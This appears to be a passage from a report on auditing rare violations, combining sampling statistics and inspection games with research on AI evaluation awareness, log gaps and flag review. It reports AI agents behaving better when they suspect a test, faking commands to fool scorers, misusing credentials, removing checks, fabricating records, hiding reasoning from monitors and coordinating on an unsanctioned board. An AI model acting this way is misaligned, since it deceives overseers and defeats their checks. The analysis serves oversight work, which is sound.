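*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The study did not measure whether models consider this question when nobody asks, or whether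 they act on their answer.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of a test affects a model's choices in its own audits, using tools that read the model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November 2026 post, cheema (2026) reports that the tools linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of its audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the audit makes the model look better or worse than it is.

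*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two kinds of suspicion that can distort a test. If a model believes the computers around it are simulations, it may do things it would not do to real ones, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better when it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

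*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which it calls very tentative, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 could take a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence mentioning that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

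An OpenAI study from the same month found the opposite pattern. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised records of real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned in their reasoning that this might be a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

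The model's guess about the purpose of the test mattered most. When it guessed correctly that the test concerned warnings, it respected them 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test concerned resisting malicious instructions, it respected them 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the study covered just six models.

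In *SayDo* (2026), a robot-control experiment, a model had to decide whether to carry out a hazardous pour. It reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then reasoned that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

Some researchers doubt that it matters much whether a model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or deleting a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. This does not settle the question, because a model can recognise a test without remarking on it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

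### Making tests harder to recognise

One reply is to build the test from real records. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and had their simulator re-create tasks from their own institute's use of it. When they showed models one real session and one simulated session, the best model picked out the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. But every model still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. Souly and colleagues write that this "may be unavoidable", because people probably don't give models such high-stakes tasks now.

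They add that the model's suspicion may not matter, because its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide if a real high-stakes task would make it just as suspicious. This argument is reasonable but hard to check for a rule whose trigger has never occurred, because there are no real records to compare with the simulation.

According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent replies from simulated tools can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations. An auditor can at least ask how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in ordinary use, a comparison that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes. If the rates are close, the test is probably not obvious, although the model could have noticed without saying so.

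Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusting its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

OpenAI's approach combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use and AI agents that search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such findings do not show how often the problem occurs in real use.

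An auditor can test staff with unannounced drills or planted cases so that they can't prepare, but they may still guess that it's a test. An unfamiliar customer or a dummy target with an odd name may be enough to tip them off. Planting many cases makes this worse. At the invented company, which has five real unapproved runs a month, an auditor who plants 20 more makes four out of five such runs fake. A reviewer who dismisses an unapproved run as a test will then usually be right. The auditor can plant fewer cases, which yields less evidence, or require staff to treat every case as real until told otherwise, which is hard to enforce.

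Even a drill that nobody recognises is an imperfect guide to a real event. The auditor can plant only the violations they have thought of, while someone who wants to break the rule will look for another way. A good result also becomes outdated quickly if the officer leaves or the software changes. Refusing a fictitious customer, which loses the company nothing, also doesn't show whether the officer would refuse its largest customer at the end of a bad quarter, when doing so could get them fired.

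## How large a sample must be to find rare violations

Staged events can't tell an auditor how often people break a rule in real work. For that the auditor has to read real records, and decide how many are enough. Suppose that a share p of the records are violations and the auditor reads n records at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The detection probability is the rest:

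1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in 20 is a violation, a sample of 60 will include at least one about 95% of the time. Samples of that size work well for accountants, who can often tolerate a deviation rate near 5%. If one record in 100,000 is a violation, a sample of 60 has a 0.06% chance of including one.

### The rule of three

An auditor who has found no violations can use the formula to calculate how high the violation rate could still be. This upper limit is usually set at the rate p at which a sample of n would have only a 5% chance of containing no violations, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

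*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can say with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 1%, but can't rule out 0.5%.

By the same arithmetic, an auditor needs a sample of about 3/p records, where p is the violation rate. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 records. Under the invented approval rule, where one run in 2 million is a violation, the auditor needs about 6 million.

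The bound is the worst rate that the sample leaves reasonably possible, not an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later decisions, in an effort to be conservative, may backfire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds compounds the pessimism. Say an auditor reads 300 records for each of ten rules and finds no violations. The bound for each rule is 1%, and the ten bounds add up to 10%. But if the ten rates did total 10%, the chance of ten clean samples would be about one in ten trillion. The correct 95% bound on the total is 1%.

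### Ten million runs or two hundred

At the invented company, 5 of the month's 10 million runs are violations, and all 5 are among the 200 covered events. If the auditor reads a fraction f of all runs at random, the chance of missing all five is (1 − f)^5. That falls to 5% when f is about 0.45, so the auditor has to read 4.5 million runs. (The rule of three gives 6 million because it treats the population as endless. An auditor who has already read millions of clean runs has fewer left in which five violations could be.)

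An auditor with a list of the 200 covered events also has to read 45% of them, but that is only 90 runs. The table shows how many records an auditor must read for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

| Violations in the month | Random sample of all 10 million runs | Random sample of the 200 covered events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 million | 190 |
| 2 | 7.8 million | 155 |
| 5 | 4.5 million | 90 |
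| 10 | 2.6 million | 51 |

Reading more of the full population helps much less than having the list. Doubling a random sample from 500,000 runs to a million raises the chance of finding at least one of the five violations only from 23% to 41%. With the list, there is little reason to sample, since reading the remaining 110 runs takes a few days at most and would catch a violation even if there were only one.

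The table assumes that reviewers recognise every violation. If they recognise 70% of them, as in the first section's table, the auditor needs to read about 64% of the records instead of 45%.

### When the list is incomplete

The list has to come from a filter, such as a script that selects runs by model version. If a bug gives the script a 10% chance of missing each covered run, the list will have about 180 runs on it. An auditor who reads them all and recognises any violations will still find at least one of the five more than 99.99% of the time. Even if the script missed half the covered runs at random, the auditor would have a 97% chance of finding at least one, but would find only two or three on average and so undercount the violations.

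Deliberate misses are much worse. Suppose all five unapproved runs are missing from the list because engineers who wanted to skip the approval gave them a different version label. The auditor reads the remaining 195 and finds that the officer approved every one. The filter caught 97.5% of the covered events, a higher share than the buggy script caught, but the probability of detecting a violation is zero.

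The auditor therefore needs to know what share of violations a filter or automated flag catches, not its overall accuracy. This matters most for violations that somebody tried to hide, and the company may not know the share. Auditors can estimate it roughly by planting cases, some of them with false labels, and can use a completeness test to check whether runs are missing from the list.

A random sample of the unlisted runs would hardly help in this case, because it protects mainly against a filter that has gone badly wrong. If the auditor read 10,000 unlisted runs, the chance of finding one of the five hidden runs would be about 0.5%. If somebody had relabelled 5,000 runs, the same sample would include at least one of them about 99% of the time.

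### Reading the likely records and sampling the rest

Auditors usually compromise by reading a large share of the records most likely to contain violations and a random sample of the rest. Statisticians call this a stratified sample, and each group of records is a stratum.

Evidence from OpenAI suggests that the random part of the sample is worth including because difficult cases, though good for finding failures, are a poor guide to how common those failures are. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of predicting whether a new model would misbehave more or less often than the last. One used a uniform random sample of earlier ChatGPT conversations, with the new model writing the next reply. The other used prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among misbehaviours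 whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, which is barely better than guessing. The comparison covers only categories of forbidden content.

Combining the two parts requires weights. At the invented company, the auditor might read every listed run and a random 10,000 of the rest, so each of the rest has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection. To estimate the total number of violations, the auditor weights each one found by 1 divided by its run's chance of selection. A violation in a listed run counts once, and one in the random sample counts about 1,000 times.

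If the auditor finds three violations on the list and one in the random part, the weighted estimate is 1,003 violations in the full population. Without weights, the estimate from four violations in 10,200 records would be about 3,900.

The weighted estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over many repeated samples. A violation with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection adds 1,000 to the estimate one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds one. This works only if every record has some chance of selection. If the auditor never samples weekend runs, weighting cannot account for the violations in them.

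An estimate that is right on average can still be useless in a single audit. Suppose three of the five violations are on the list and somebody has hidden the other two. In 99.8% of audits, the random part will miss both hidden violations and the estimate will be 3. In the other 0.2%, it will be about 1,003. The average is 5, but no audit would report 5. An honest report would give the three violations from the list separately and add the rule-of-three upper bound for the rest, which is about 3,000.

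The auditor can do better by guessing where hidden violations might be. Say the customers with access to the unguarded version made 20,000 other runs that month. If the auditor reads 2,000 of these and the two hidden violations are among the 20,000, the chance of finding at least one rises from 0.2% to 19%. Each violation found there would count ten times in the estimate, because the auditor read one in ten of those runs. A bad guess wastes some reading time but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the auditor still samples randomly from the rest of the population.

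### Announcing the rate and hiding the date

These calculations assume that violations do not depend on the audit. But a company that gains by breaking a rule can choose when and where to break it, and can change its conduct in response to the audit. A branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s deals with this problem, and *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) surveys that work.

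A small table is enough to show the basic result. Suppose that skipping approvals for a month is worth 10 to the company, in some unit of money, and that getting caught costs it 90. An inspection costs the auditor 2, and an unnoticed violation costs the auditor 40 in reputation. For simplicity, an inspection always catches a violation. All the numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is the auditor's payoff and the second is the company's.

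| | Company follows the rule | Company skips approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor inspects | −2, 0 | −2, −90 |
| Auditor stays away | 0, 0 | −40, 10 |

If the company always followed the rule, the auditor would save money by not inspecting. But then the company would gain by skipping approvals, which would give the auditor a reason to inspect. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side acts at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. The auditor inspects in 10% of months, so the company's expected gain from skipping approvals is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as from complying. The company skips approvals in 5% of months, so not inspecting costs the auditor an average of 0.05 × 40 = 2, the same as an inspection.

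A heavier penalty does not reduce violations here. If getting caught cost the company 190, the auditor would need to inspect in only 5% of months. The company would still skip approvals in 5% of months, because that rate depends on the auditor's payoffs.

The auditor can escape this by announcing an inspection rate in advance and sticking to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If the company knows that the auditor will inspect in 11% of months, skipping approvals has an expected payoff of −1, and a company that cares only about money will follow the rule. The auditor's average cost falls from 2 a month to 0.22. But the auditor has to keep inspecting at that rate even after the company complies, when every inspection looks like a waste of money.

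According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a company complies when the detection probability is higher than d/(d + b), where d is its gain from an undetected violation and b is its loss from a detected one. With the 2.3% chance of catching a violation in the first section's table, the loss would have to be more than 43 times the gain. Avenhaus also finds that if inspections sometimes accuse an innocent party, full compliance is no longer an equilibrium unless the inspector commits to a policy in advance.

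Avenhaus checks a version of this model against ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In his model, the best rate of checks is the fare divided by the fine, and he reports that Munich's figures roughly fit. But the model also predicts that fines will cover the cost of the inspectors, and in Munich they covered only about half. He suggests this is partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before a check. He adds that inspectors should work hardest where cheaters gain the most.

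How the auditor spreads inspections over time matters too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, while the other side can count them. If the inspector has one inspection in twelve months and the penalty equals the gain from a violation, the best plan under the paper's formula is to inspect with a chance of 1 in 13 in each of the first eleven months and 2 in 13 in the last. The company can still expect 11/13, or 85%, of what a violation would be worth with no inspector, because it can violate early and probably escape, or wait until the inspection is over and then violate without risk.

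Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can commit to the random schedule, the other side complies as long as any inspections remain. An auditor would therefore do well never to run out of inspections. A separate random draw each month, with an 11% chance of a visit, would give about 1.3 visits a year, and the company would never know that it was safe from inspection. However, about a quarter of years would pass without a visit, and whoever pays the auditor would have to accept that.

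The inspector in von Stengel's model can catch a violation only while it is in progress, but an auditor can find a January violation by reading the log in June. Surprise still matters because a company with notice can alter the log, and some violations leave no log entry.

The games also model the company as a single person who weighs gains against losses. At the invented company, an engineer who skips an approval saves an hour while the company bears the penalty, so a threat that would deter the company may do little to deter the engineer. No penalty will deter an officer who honestly believes the rule doesn't apply.

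### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Sample size also limits tests of models. A company might promise that its model will never explain how to make a chemical weapon. To show with 95% confidence that the model does so less than once in a billion answers, testers would need three billion answers without a violation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

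*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, is the best-known attempt to forecast rare violations from small tests. A model's answer to the same query varies between attempts, so a query that it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. By measuring it, testers can see how close each query came to getting a harmful answer, even if the model refused every query in the test.

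Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, fit a trend to how the highest value grows with the number of queries, and extend that trend to the scale of deployment. With invented numbers, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so ten times as many queries brought the logarithm a third closer to zero. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a logarithm of about −6.1, or a probability of 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a logarithm of about −4.1, or a probability of 1.7%. The method is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, such values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and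 colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

If the forecasts for the queries are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This is the detection formula again, except that each query has its own p. The chance can be high even if every p is low.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with queries that another model wrote about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries had an average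 error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword. In that check, the method correctly predicted whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

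Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise using a fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm and offer a more efficient way to measure harm itself. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then sample from that version. Each harmful answer counts as p/q, where p is the real model's probability of writing it and q is the unsafe version's. This is the same weighting the auditor uses, and it is unbiased for the same reason and under the same condition: the unsafe version must have some chance of writing anything the real model could write.

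With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, which takes the plain method 10 to 20 times as many samples. They also found that testing each query once can miss most of the queries that can draw a harmful reply. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it answered each once with its most likely words. After 10,000 random attempts per query, it had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

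The method needs the model's weights and depends on an automated judge that makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could write harmful answers that the judge fails to detect.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Angell and colleagues asked another model to reword harmful queries without trying to trick the model being tested. For one model, rewording a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful answer from under one in a million to 19%. An estimate from a test set that lacks the wordings real users choose can therefore be off by orders of magnitude, even before it is extrapolated to more queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people who want harmful answers may change their queries in response to the model.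 They checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas companies handle billions of queries a day.

The method can also miss behaviour with a narrow trigger, because it relies on risk rising smoothly from ordinary queries to the worst ones. A test that included no Anthropic researchers would probably miss the planted behaviour described earlier, in which a model flattered only those researchers, since the behaviour would not affect the ten highest values.

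*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of rare behavior without access to the model's internals, which would suit an outside auditor. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate the chance of an extremely long answer, Eshra and colleagues find the prompts that give the longest tenth of answers, search near those for prompts that give longer ones, and repeat. Four steps, each with a probability of one in ten, reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. As few as 200 evaluations were enough, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a separate model generates the prompts by a mathematical procedure, and Eshra and colleagues say that the results are reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often something happens in deployment.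 They tested only overlong and repetitive answers.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a simulation that starts from real user requests. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several model releases. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator and present this as a search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. Averaged over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did not beat a naive forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better on most of those whose frequency changed substantially.

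This method does not extrapolate, so the rule of three still applies to it. OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and that a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of catching it is about 10%. Outside auditors usually can't get the private conversations. When OpenAI used 100,000 public ones instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be useful.

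The past conversations also have to include the kind of use the rule covers. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT Enterprise customers, developers who use OpenAI's API, and OpenAI's own employees. These groups are the most likely to have an unguarded model, but an auditor of the approval rule would find none of their earlier runs in the data.

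## How flagged activity reaches a human reviewer

Reviewers inside AI companies mostly read records that an automated monitor has flagged, rather than records sampled at random. A small team reads some of the flags and passes a few to someone who can act on them.

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI use this arrangement to watch the AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) inside the two companies. "Offline" means that the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted, so a flag can't prevent the action, only limit what follows.

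At the fictional company, an unapproved run can be missed at any step between the log and the manager. Engineers, lawyers and whoever sets the review team's budget each decide how much logged activity reaches the manager, probably without having considered the approval rule.

### Gaps in the log

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools and can let an event through, remove data from it or block it. The agent works from a record that omits blocked events, while a compliance reviewer gets a separate record of every event the monitor observed, with the monitor's verdict on each. An auditor given the agent's record would miss the blocked attempts. Neither record would contain a run that bypassed the monitor.

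Logs also lose entries by accident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset and wiped the latest entries.

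To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the unsanctioned board where the agents had communicated, and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. That is a good result, but OpenAI already knew about this incident and was collecting records on it.

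In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made the transcript show one command while a different one ran. The agents were trying to fool their test's automated scorer. Every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### How long records last

Suppose the invented company deletes the contents of all runs after 30 days, and the auditor visits at the end of each quarter. By then about ten of the quarter's fifteen violations have no record left, so the auditor cannot find them by drawing a larger sample.

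Companies have good reasons to delete transcripts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as the purpose of collecting them requires, and leaves the company to work out the number of days. Customers may insist on a shorter period. A security firm that uses the unguarded model to attack its own network would not want a transcript of every weakness on another company's server, and could require immediate deletion in its contract. Reviewers may then be unable to examine the most sensitive runs.

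The company could keep flagged records longer than the rest. At a flag rate of 0.1%, this would affect 10,000 of the 10 million runs, nearly all from customers who had done nothing wrong. It could also delete the conversations but keep a log entry for each run on the unguarded version, with the time, account, model version and any approval. That would be enough to check the approval rule, because a run breaks the rule if its approval is missing. It would not be enough to check a rule about what the model may write, such as a ban on explaining how to make a weapon, because the entry would not include the model's output.

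Totals can still help an auditor who can't see individual records. If the company reports 200 runs on the unguarded version and 195 approvals, each for a single run, then at least five runs had no approval. There could be more, because some approved runs may never happen. If the officer had also approved three runs that customers then cancelled, the totals would be 200 and 198, and only two of the five violations would show.

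A company can also have a model sort its records into categories and report the counts. METR did this with the agents' messages and plotted the counts by hour. The number of messages peaked on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 60% of them concerned the attack on Hugging Face. That surge is easy to see in the counts, but five unapproved runs among ten million would not be. Companies that publish counts also tend to leave out very small groups, where rare violations fall, because a count of one or two can identify a customer.

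The counts also depend on the classifier's instructions. METR found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they were based on looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

### What sets off a flag

Suppose the invented company has a very good monitor, which catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of other runs. In a month with five violations among ten million runs, it would produce about 10,000 wrong flags and four or five correct ones, so only about one flag in 2,200 would point to a violation.

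Those rates depend on a threshold that somebody has to choose. A monitor typically scores each record and flags those above the threshold. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, measured how much this choice matters for Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, on a set of regulatory cases. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. Qwen3Guard scored 0.158 with its standard threshold and 0.804 after they reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs of cases. Alibaba did not build the classifier for regulatory cases, so the low score is not surprising, but a company that installed it without adjustment would have missed most of the violations it could detect.

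Sadhu and colleagues tested fast detectors on cases that each paired a written rule with a scenario. Their main finding is that none of these detectors became less accurate when the rule was deleted, shuffled or replaced with another. In their example, a rule requires a company to delete data within 90 days, and the company has kept the data for 400 days. The detector flags the case correctly, but it also flags the case when the rule is missing or concerns something else.

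Some of these detectors never receive the rule, so the result was inevitable for them. Another, Latent Policy Guard, receives the rule and correctly cited the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. Models that reasoned step by step avoided the problem, though reasoning about every run would take far more computation than producing a quick score.

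A detector that ignores the rule can look accurate for years if the scenarios that sound bad are usually the ones that break it. Sadhu and colleagues found that a simple word-counting model did well on four of seven public compliance benchmarks without being given the policy, so a high score on those four is weak evidence that a detector applies a rule. The problem would become visible when a company changed a limit in its policy from, say, 90 days to 30 and the detector kept flagging the same records.

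The approval rule is hard to check with a monitor that reads only the conversation, because approvals are recorded in a different system. A monitor that reacted to hacking would flag all 200 covered runs, but its average rate of wrong flags would hardly change, because 195 extra flags are a small share of 10,000 runs. The company has to connect the monitor to the approval log before it can use the flags to identify violations of this rule.

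### What an agent's explanation gives away

When an agent does the work, a monitor can also read the agent's stated reasons. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested how often those reasons would alert a reader. They set up each of twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant and told it about an environmental regulation that covered large purchases. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones, and in many trials a manager or employee pressed the assistant to save money or hurry.

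The researchers classified 6,743 trials in which the assistants chose an uncertified supplier. In 96.0% of these, the explanation mentioned the regulation, often while arguing for an exception. The other 4.0% discussed only price, quality or delivery. The share that omitted the regulation ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% between models and did not track how often each model broke the rule. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the four most compliant models but had the two highest shares of explanations that omitted the regulation.

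The 4.0% probably understates the share of violations that are silent in everyday use. In the basic trials, which put no pressure on the assistant, 7% to 27% of violations were silent, depending on the model. Under pressure, the share was 8% or less for every model, perhaps because a demand to ignore the rule brings up the rule. However, Okamoto and colleagues counted an uncertified purchase as a violation even when the instructions said certification was not mandatory, and an assistant has less reason to mention a rule it is free to ignore.

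Someone who relies on the explanation would miss silent violations, but a script that compared each order with the list of certified suppliers would catch all of them. Explanations matter more for conduct that can't be checked against a list, such as an agent quietly weakening a safety test.

METR examined monitoring of that kind of conduct in early 2026. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the models of that time, which relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, would have great difficulty defeating the monitors.

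That reassurance has since weakened. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its reasoning. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The researchers were deliberately trying to make the model evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules.

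The two findings make one of OpenAI's figures hard to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be, but the number of flags would also have fallen if the monitors had become worse at reading Astra's reasoning.

### Five hundred reviews for ten thousand flags

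The invented company's reviewers can read 500 flags a month. If they draw them at random, each violation has a 0.9 × 500/10,000 = 4.5% chance of reaching a reviewer. By the detection formula from the previous section, the chance that they read at least one of the five violations is 1 − (1 − 0.045)^5, or about 21%. Without a monitor, reviewing 500 of the ten million runs at random would give them a 0.025% chance of reading at least one.

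The company could hire more reviewers, reduce wrong flags or have reviewers start with the highest-ranked flags. The table compares the results.

| How the reviewers choose | Chance that they read a given violation | Chance that they read at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 500 flags at random | 4.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 flags at random | 9% | 38% |
| 500 at random, after the monitor halves its wrong flags | 9% | 38% |
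| Top 500, which include 20% of the flagged violations | 18% | 63% |
| Top 500, which include 60% of the flagged violations | 54% | 98% |
| Top 500, which include 1% of the flagged violations | 0.9% | 4% |

If the monitor caught 99% of violations instead of 90%, the chance that random reviews find at least one would rise only from 21% to 22%, because reviewers would still read one flag in twenty. Reviewing flags in ranked order helps more than doubling the number of reviewers, even if the ranking is mediocre.

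But ranking can make things worse, as the last row shows. Companies often rank by severity, meaning how much harm the event would do if the flag were correct. An unapproved run against a customer's own test server looks mild by that standard, so it could rank below thousands of alarming but harmless conversations. Reviewers who always started at the top would almost never reach it. Setting aside 50 of the 500 reviews for random flags further down would add only about two percentage points, so the company is better off fixing the ranking.

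For this rule, the company can fix the problem by filtering for flags on the 200 covered runs and reading them all. There would be between about five and 200 flags, depending on what triggers the monitor. The filter would miss any runs that somebody had relabelled, as in the previous section.

An auditor can learn how good the ranking is by planting violations and counting how many reach a person. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks (transcripts that its staff write to resemble a misbehaving model), but not how many of them pass later filters and reach human review. At the invented company, the first figure would be 90% and the second 4.5%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which GovAI considers weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases.

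Coverage figures have a similar gap, because they describe what a monitor reads and not how many of its flags staff read. OpenAI wrote in September that it monitors the full trajectories (every step in a task) of Astra and similar models inside the company, including their reasoning, and had extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. A company could meet this broad commitment while its staff read one flag in twenty.

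The broadest outside look at internal agents is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its executive summary gives no figure for the share of agent activity that no human reviewed, but it concludes that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. Routine review is a weaker safeguard than an active investigation, which begins only after something has looked wrong.

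### Reading the Hugging Face transcripts

The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard review can be even when people know which incident they are looking for. The three investigators had the 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If each had been only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all.

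AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The investigators checked by hand a small number of passages that the agents had selected. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, but often failed to highlight the most important findings.

METR warns readers about errors in the investigation. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The automated search for faked commands missed the ones faked by the agent that had started the message board.

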